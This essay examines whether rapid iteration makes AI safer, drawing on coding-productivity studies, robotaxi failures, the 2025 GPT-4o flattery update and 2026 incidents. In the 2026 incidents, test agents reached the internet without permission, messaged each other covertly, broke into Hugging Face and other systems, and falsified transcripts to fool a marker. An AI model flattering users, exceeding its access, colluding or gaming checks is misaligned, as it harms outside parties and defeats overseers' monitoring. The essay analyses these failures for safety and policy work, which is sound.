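Two studies from 2026 tracked what programmers did, so they don't depend on programmers' memories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can examine before accepting. The records covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

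The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared developers who took up AI with colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. Their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. The typical pull request also nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

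Evidence from software development gives some support to learning by doing. Developers produced only about 12% more when they started using AI, but the gain grew as they used it and, by one estimate, was almost double after nine months. Better AI models arrived during the same period, and productive people may use AI more, so practice may explain only part of the growth.

The quality of the company's code did not obviously fall. The share of changes that it later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures miss faults that take months to show and code that works but is hard to maintain.

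Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests reviewed by a person therefore rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, and the number with a reviewer's comment to about 1.7 times, which gives a rough idea of how the company's learning changed.

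| For every 100 pull requests before the target | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so they may well have learned more in total. But the number of changes that no person reviewed increased ninefold. AI reviewers covered many of these, and may have caught faults that a tired colleague would have missed. However, AI review does less than human review to help the staff understand their own program, which matters when it breaks because of a problem the AI review didn't catch.

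Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors suitably. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. Reviewing AI's code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds than human code.

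*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code was released. It matched users of AI tools with developers who had been similarly active a year earlier, in a sample of more than 100,000. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more changes to code, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

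The explanation is that code needs human work, such as review and planning, before it becomes a product, and AI substitutes poorly for that work. Demirer and colleagues measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort matter equally, an assumption made here to keep the sum simple, output at one stage of the work is

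output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3).

If code and effort both start at 1, output is also 1. If code then rises to 2.8 and effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%. A company in that position would gain almost nothing from writing code still faster, but a good deal from adding reviewers.

This matters for learning because developers can't see how users react to a change until they release it. Measured by releases, developers ran 30% more trials, a real increase but far smaller than the increase in their activity. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, so the same amount of experience was spread over more products. Their figures leave out software that companies write for themselves,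 and good apps may take longer than three months to find an audience.

### Cruise and Waymo

General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo each passed a million driverless miles in early 2023. By that autumn Cruise claimed more than five million and Waymo had more than seven million. Cruise was expanding to new cities faster. It ran services in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin, had launched in Houston, and was testing in many other places. Waymo carried passengers mainly in San Francisco and Phoenix, where it had opened its driverless service to the public in 2020.

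On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her badly.

Cruise corrected the software in about five weeks by recalling 950 cars for an update that would keep them still after such a crash. It did much worse at informing regulators. Staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the day after the crash, but they relied on a video, played over a poor internet connection, to show what had happened. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In 2024, Cruise admitted sending a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

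Cruise therefore ran many trials and learned quickly from the technical fault, but still lost the chance to run more. Its rapid expansion may have encouraged the secrecy, since the company needed permission from many governments at once, but one company's failure can't prove that. Waymo had also been testing for more years than Cruise.

In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same truck. Cars that run the same software repeat the same mistake, so the second collision taught the company almost nothing new. Shared software also lets one correction reach every car, and Waymo had updated its whole fleet by mid-January.

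Waymo's cars drove 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. Waymo estimates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo chose the method of comparison, but the data on its crashes come from reports it must file with the government. This is impressive evidence that a company can expand a risky technology while keeping it safer than what it replaces.

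Deaths are so rare that even 127 million miles say little about them. The RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet that drives two million miles a week needs more than two and a half years to cover that distance, while one ten times as large needs about three months. Running more trials is the only way to learn some things about rare harms from experience in a reasonable time. But the miles count fully only if the software stays much the same, and Waymo keeps changing it.

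Even after a hundred million miles of mostly safe driving, Waymo's cars did not reliably stop for school buses. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin had counted 19 occasions that school year on which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. At least five came after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, and the district's cameras helped to reveal that this first fix had not worked. Waymo recalled the software in December.

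### When a faster pace helped

People learned more from a faster pace when they were trying the same thing repeatedly and could explain each failure before the next attempt. SpaceX and Waymo benefited from the large number of Falcon 9 flights and Waymo trips because each one tested a design much like the last. SpaceX could launch Falcon 1 again eight weeks after a failure because it knew what had gone wrong. When it changed Starship substantially, it lost some of the benefit of earlier flights, and launching again quickly did not restore it.

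The useful pace therefore depends on how long people need to find the cause of a problem and check the fix. Slower trials waste time, while faster ones create the backlog that supporters of pacing warn about. An AI company that replaces its model every few weeks runs many trials, but each new model is more like a new version of Starship than another flight of Falcon 9.

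## Whether AI failures are noticed and corrected in time

An AI company can learn from a failure only after someone notices it. It then has to limit the damage and correct the cause before the failure happens again. How quickly it does so depends a good deal on who can see the failure. In 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when an update made it flatter them. In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, broke into other organisations' systems during tests that few people were watching.

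### A weekend of flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version agreed with users far too readily. It encouraged their anger and rash plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, the model responded by praising hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

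The episode lasted only about five days. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short failure reached many of them.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery before, but no test in the release process measured it. The standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

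Several changes that had each looked like an improvement combined to cause the problem. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. Popper had warned reformers against changing several things at once.

The programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but he compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025). OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked fine.

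This is good evidence for fast iteration. Users exposed a fault that the tests had missed, OpenAI could reverse it, and the correction changed how the company judged later models. But testers had warned OpenAI before the release, so it could have learned much of the lesson by listening to them.

Restoring the old version also removed only the flattery that the update had added. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update came out, and Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother in August, months after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. If the lawsuits over these deaths are right about ChatGPT's part in them, the restored version had a milder form of the same fault, and it stayed in use because there had been no sudden change for people to notice.

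### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

On 8 May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet without permission. It was in training, and staff had accidentally given it a task that required outside files. The attempt failed. Four days later, another agent left a message for other agents, which were supposed to be working separately. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet. OpenAI reported that an internal team saw some of this activity at about that time.

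A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced it to AI agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, revoked the access the agents had gained and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents found another way to leave each other messages.

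Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in.

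Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had been attacking its internal systems too. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords, but Hugging Face had already done so, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI connected the two attacks on 20 July and told the public the next day.

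Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the problem almost two months before the company understood it. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the message board meant, and their repairs addressed the agents' access but not their habit of working together. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

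The delay also made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the company's systems became more common as training went on. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, which reinforced it. The model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board was open, and the company was not learning from the failure in that period.

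### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing company.

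Anthropic informed the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 computers. The public registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour. This limited the damage, but Anthropic didn't learn from the removal that its model was responsible.

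The failures were also rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found only six in which a model had broken into a real system. Before July it had generally checked just a sample of such records after the fact. If it picks the sample at random and recognises every break-in it reads, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of runs checked)⁶.

Checking 1% of the runs would have given Anthropic about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six, and checking 10% a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, it would have had to check about 40%. Running more trials produces more records, so a company that reads the same number of records every year will check a smaller share of them.

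The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. That may be too harsh, since Anthropic found them within two days of starting to look, but it had not looked in the three months before bad news from a competitor.

Anthropic's understanding of the cause also changed. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain its actions. By the end of the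 month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two faults in the models. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

### How long discovery took

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. OpenAI's agents also interfered in June with a US government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this only in August and told the government in September.

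| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public knew | Who was affected | What changed | Similar failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–28 April 2025 | By 27 April | At once, through use | ChatGPT's users | Update withdrawn; flattery tests added | Alleged in lawsuits |
| Anthropic's break-ins | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July | Three organisations | Live monitoring; stricter rules for outside testers | Reported in UK tests in August |
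| Hugging Face break-in | Signs from May 2026; attack 11–13 July | Some staff in May; the attack on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face and users of two other services | More isolation and monitoring; clearer rules for raising an alarm | 20 September |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | September | A US government service | Contributed to September's pause, by the Associated Press's account | 20 September |
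| UK institute's tests | Before August 2026 | By 4 August | 4 August | Systems on the live internet | New tests; further study of the models' motives | At OpenAI in September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September 2026 | Apparently the same day | By 25 September | An outside online service | Training paused for 11 days; research systems repaired | Deliberate tests found more ways out |

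ChatGPT's users and staff noticed its flattery within a weekend. The break-ins during tests took much longer to discover because no customers were using the models, and the people who might have complained didn't know where the attack came from. This is a problem for the idea that people learn from experience automatically, because running more private tests produces more failures without adding people to notice them.

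OpenAI took about ten weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the summer, but it responded to September's incident in about a day, which suggests that it had improved. The monitoring it introduced in August may explain the faster response, though the September incident may also have been easier to notice.

The table probably makes discovery look faster than it is, because it can include only failures that somebody has found. A break-in from last spring that nobody has noticed yet would be missing from the table, even though its delay would be longer than any listed.

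### What the break-ins taught

An accelerationist can make a strong case from these events. The agents did real damage, but as far as anyone knows they hurt nobody. As a result, companies learned things that few people would have anticipated.

The best example is the danger of giving agents impossible tasks. The test OpenAI's agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up about a fifth of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that couldn't do a task kept looking for another way to succeed, and some looked outside the company. OpenAI now tries to train its models to report a broken task or stop safely. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable before they assign it.

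Anthropic also discovered that the wording of a test matters. It had told its models that they had no internet access, which was false. It now advises telling models not to use the internet, an instruction that still applies if someone has left a connection open.

Researchers also used the incidents to design experiments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice tasks that it could cheat at, then put it in simulations based partly on the UK tests and the Hugging Face attack. The model tried to escape and attacked simulated companies. Before this training, the model did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, and Anthropic obtained it without harming anyone. But the simulations don't show that its ordinary models are safe, since two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5,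 had already broken into real systems.

Newer models may also be getting better at stopping when their targets are real. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model concluded that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered this likely but then reasoned that its target wasn't real, and the newest model stopped once it had determined that its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases, and OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite trend, because an unreleased research model drove the attack on Hugging Face.

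### Warnings that changed nothing

The most useful reforms built on ideas OpenAI was already using. It had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the cybersecurity tests. The agents had often written that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since improved some of its monitors with the incident in mind.

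More than a year earlier, in April 2025, Stix and colleagues had recommended such precautions, advising companies to extend their safety policies to AI they used internally, monitor it and restrict access to it. In May 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a study of the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study described 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The companies had supplied the models and much of the information for the study.

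A defender of trial and error can answer that this is how people behave. Advice about a danger competes with a lot of other advice, and people choose which to follow after a public embarrassment. This is largely true, and OpenAI did move quickly after 20 July. But it means that OpenAI gained motivation from the break-in more than knowledge. It also doesn't explain why the smaller failures didn't motivate anyone. In theory, small early errors prevent large ones, but OpenAI had small errors in May, June and the first week of July, and each time it either carried on or fixed the symptom.

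Speed was part of the problem at least at Anthropic, which by the spring of 2026 was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating. In April the company stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of those in use as faulty and removed them until they were fixed. Even then, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the faulty tasks it missed contributed to the break-ins, and that worse incidents would have happened without the month's work. This account is close to what supporters of pacing predict, but it is the company's own, and nobody can check what would have happened without the pause.

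Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment "of this severity" either. Three models, each newer than the last, had broken into real systems before the company knew about any of the break-ins.

### What airlines share

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misread an instruction, descended too early over high ground and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

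The American government responded by setting up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an honest mistake that a pilot reports promptly. When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates without needing the airline's consent.

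In the summer of 2026, AI companies shared some lessons, which helped uncover other failures. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and by 24 July Anthropic had found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic's later experiments used details that OpenAI had passed on. But all of this depended on OpenAI's decision to disclose. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in the FBI, so silence would have been risky. A company has much less reason to disclose a near miss with no outside victim.

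The investigation was also very different from a plane crash investigation. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company, received more than a thousand unedited transcripts and took no payment. Their review corrected the first reports, which said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to find out how the test was marked. Many already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly expected the marker to check their method too. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main reason for their behaviour.

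However, OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). An airline can't limit a safety board's investigation in this way. The limit excluded most of the period in which OpenAI had missed the warnings, so the only account of how it handled them is its own. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators said they had noted every cut that was important to their conclusions.

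METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, proposes an industry body that would collect incident reports, with an exemption from competition law so that companies could share safety practices.

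Some features of aviation will be hard to copy in AI. Pilots report their mistakes because they expect leniency. OpenAI published its technical report in the same week that Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and lawyers might well advise the next company to disclose less. Full crash investigations often take a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. Even METR's version of an investigation could take weeks or months. Agent transcripts, the equivalent of the flight recorder, may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, apparently to fool the automatic marker.

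Even the aviation industry sometimes learns too slowly. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The same flight-control software was involved in both crashes, which killed 346 people in total. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and it didn't carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020. No AI regulator has yet taken comparable action against a model with a known fault.

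### Duties to report an AI incident

Public databases record AI failures after they become known. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one, and its entry on the Claude break-ins is *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). These databases help researchers compare cases, but they can't include incidents that companies keep secret.

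Some governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

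These laws may not cover the incidents that developers could learn the most from. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face did neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI could have disputed whether its incident met those conditions. Pilots, by contrast, can report a near miss in which nobody was hurt, and United's was worth reporting because the next crew might be less lucky.

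It is also unclear how far AI laws apply to systems that companies use internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. But a company that wanted to avoid a legal duty could dispute that reading.

The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't make the company look for incidents. Anthropic publicly disclosed its break-ins six days after identifying them, which would have been well within California's limit, but the first had happened about three months before the disclosure.

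## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

Even a company that finds a fault within a day and corrects it within a week gains little if the correction fails on its next model. A parent who catches a toddler stealing biscuits can move the tin to a high shelf, but two years later the child can reach it by climbing on a chair. The parent still knows that the child likes biscuits, but needs another way to keep them out of reach. Fast iteration makes AI safer only if later models have similar faults and the corrections still work on models that are better at getting round them.

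### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on AI progress being gradual enough for lessons from weaker systems to hold for stronger ones. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this assumption approximate continuity. They expect general AI ability to rise fairly smoothly and predictably, with no large jumps, as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort.

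If Shah and colleagues are right, developers can test their safety methods on each model and discover their mistakes as models improve. They can prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale are likely to bring, and leave stronger systems for later. For example, they can strengthen a model's sandbox before the model can copy its own weights out. Shah and colleagues also value iterative deployment because users may discover an ability that the company has missed.

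Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of them, rather than wait for a disaster and learn from it. Continuity is their reason for trusting forecasts based on past trends. But a good forecast doesn't guarantee good preparation. Google DeepMind published this advice about closed environments more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs.

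The plan can tolerate sudden gains in capability if they meet three conditions. No single gain must take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably. The gains must be rare enough for developers to handle each one with reasonable effort. They must also be narrow, because a model that suddenly became brilliant at finding software flaws but remained poor at planning would struggle to carry out a long attack.

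Shah and colleagues have fairly good evidence that broad ability has risen smoothly so far. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Performance on single tasks is less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which a model had jumped from guessing to more than 90% correct. GPT-3 made one such jump, on mathematical word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in computing power.

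All this evidence concerns ability. A model's score in mathematics can rise exactly as predicted while its tendency to deceive people changes unexpectedly. The plan also covers AI only up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. It leaves new risks from superintelligence, the ones that worry Eliezer Yudkowsky most, for later work.

The assumption also doesn't limit how much ability can rise in a given period of time. If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of research could multiply within months. Ability would then still rise smoothly relative to the work put in, but the change would be very sudden for institutions such as schools and parliaments. Shah and colleagues accept this and conclude that AI would have to speed up safety work as well.

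### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to align AI correctly on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often writes as if this meant that they could learn nothing beforehand. Christiano argues that researchers can produce small versions of alignment failures and study them. They can also set standards for understanding what happens inside a model and check whether they meet those standards.

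Christiano expects developers to keep training AI systems as their abilities gradually rise, rather than train a weak system and then suddenly rely on a vastly stronger one. He also thinks an AI would struggle to hide its abilities until it was strong enough to strike, because training favours models that do impressive things. He argues that before any AI could design a devastating new technology, people would have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

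Yudkowsky's hardest case is an AI that pretends to be well behaved, since the pretence would hide its other faults. Christiano replies that researchers can study pretence in advance. He argues that solving it would let them see the other faults and work on those next, and that the other faults hardly matter if they fail to solve it.

Christiano concedes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but that a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Companies could therefore press on without learning a lesson that researchers had the means to learn. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder for science. The concession weakens the accelerationist case more than his own, because the accelerationist case relies on people acting on what they learn.

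### Yudkowsky on smooth causes and sudden effects

Yudkowsky had given his answer nine months earlier, in a written discussion of one of Christiano's older essays (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He says that physics is continuous but doesn't always produce things that "look smooth to a human brain". An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. Historians can find a precursor to almost anything, but such precursors are little help to people who need a warning.

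In one of his examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave, because its operators would notice the other 5%, but an AI that is certain it can hide everything has no such reason. The two AIs differ slightly in ability but behave completely differently. The operators of the weaker one would see good behaviour and might conclude that their training had worked.

A sum based on a point in Shah and colleagues' discussion of measurement shows how a steady improvement can look sudden. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that an AI has the same chance of getting each one right, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Then

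chance of finishing the task = (chance of getting one step right)¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Progress that looks steady when researchers measure single steps can look almost flat for a long time and then rise rapidly when they measure finished tasks. Shah and colleagues cite research that explains most apparent jumps this way, which supports their view that the underlying progress is smooth. They also admit that people usually care about the finished task, since a hacker who gets only nine of ten steps right doesn't break in. Researchers may also identify the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them.

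Yudkowsky has therefore shown that gradual progress can produce sudden danger, but not that it will. His favourite evidence is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano considers natural selection a weak comparison, because developers can deliberately shape how a model learns. He prefers the comparison with animal breeding, and thinks people who bred an animal for friendliness would quite likely get a friendly one, at least up to a point.

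The events of 2026 are some evidence against the idea that an AI would wait to act until it could hide everything. OpenAI's agents admitted their doubts in writing while people could still stop them, which gave researchers a great deal to study. However, that evidence would not include any agent that hid successfully.

### Christiano in late 2026

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim for complete control. If he is right, today's faults resemble the dangerous ones, and studying them is worthwhile.

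Christiano is less hopeful about the corrections, and calls the available fixes "promising but partial". When developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The first model that cheats in a new, subtler way may also look like a success, because the old tests don't catch it.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the interview. Christiano says the most obvious mistake in his past forecasts was expecting much slower progress. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment methods are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong, and he wants to slow down until security and alignment improve.

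In 2022, Christiano already thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would permanently disempower humanity, though he says his estimates aren't based on a quantitative model. But his position in 2026 shows that someone can believe people can learn useful lessons from weaker systems and still oppose moving fast, because the lessons take time to learn and he thinks there may be very little time left.

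### Methods that lasted and tests that weakened

RLHF is a strong example of a safety method that carried over from weaker systems to stronger ones. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later to build ChatGPT. Its weaknesses carried over too, including the tendency to reward answers that merely please people.

Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, believes developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models change. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from the failures, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly on their predecessors.

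Another reason for optimism is that language models have picked up much of their understanding of human values from human writing. In 2019 prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand those values. AlphaGo Zero, a leading system of that period, had learned by playing millions of games of Go against itself, and it was unclear how to teach human values to such a system.

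This was good news, but it is also a case of lessons failing to carry over, because some of the worries researchers had about game-playing systems didn't fit the next kind of AI. Another change of method could also make some of today's reassuring results obsolete. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their plan if developers abandoned the current approach to building AI.

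Safeguards can also weaken without any change of method, as OpenAI's controls on single actions did when its models began working for long periods.

Tests are less reliable when models recognise them. For the 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made the models behave better, and could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

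Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of other situations. If it recognises 30% of its tests, its developer will see it misbehave in 7% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of its tests, the developer will see a rate of 1%, even though the successor is no safer.

Models can mistake a real situation for an artificial one, as Mythos 5 did when it first believed its target was real and then reasoned that it wasn't. A model that often encounters artificial situations in training may treat a real one as another exercise.

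Developers can also run out of hard enough tests. Once every system gets full marks, the scores no longer show which is more capable. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

### The race between capability and correction

By the time a learning cycle ends, the newest model may be well ahead of the one that failed. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, then

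growth in task length during the cycle = 2^(length of cycle ÷ doubling time).

If the length of the tasks AI models can handle doubles every four months, then by the time a two-month cycle produces a correction, the newest model can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as at the start of the cycle. After a twelve-month cycle, it can handle tasks eight times as long.

| Learning cycle | Task length doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
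|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 64 times | 8 times | 2.8 times |

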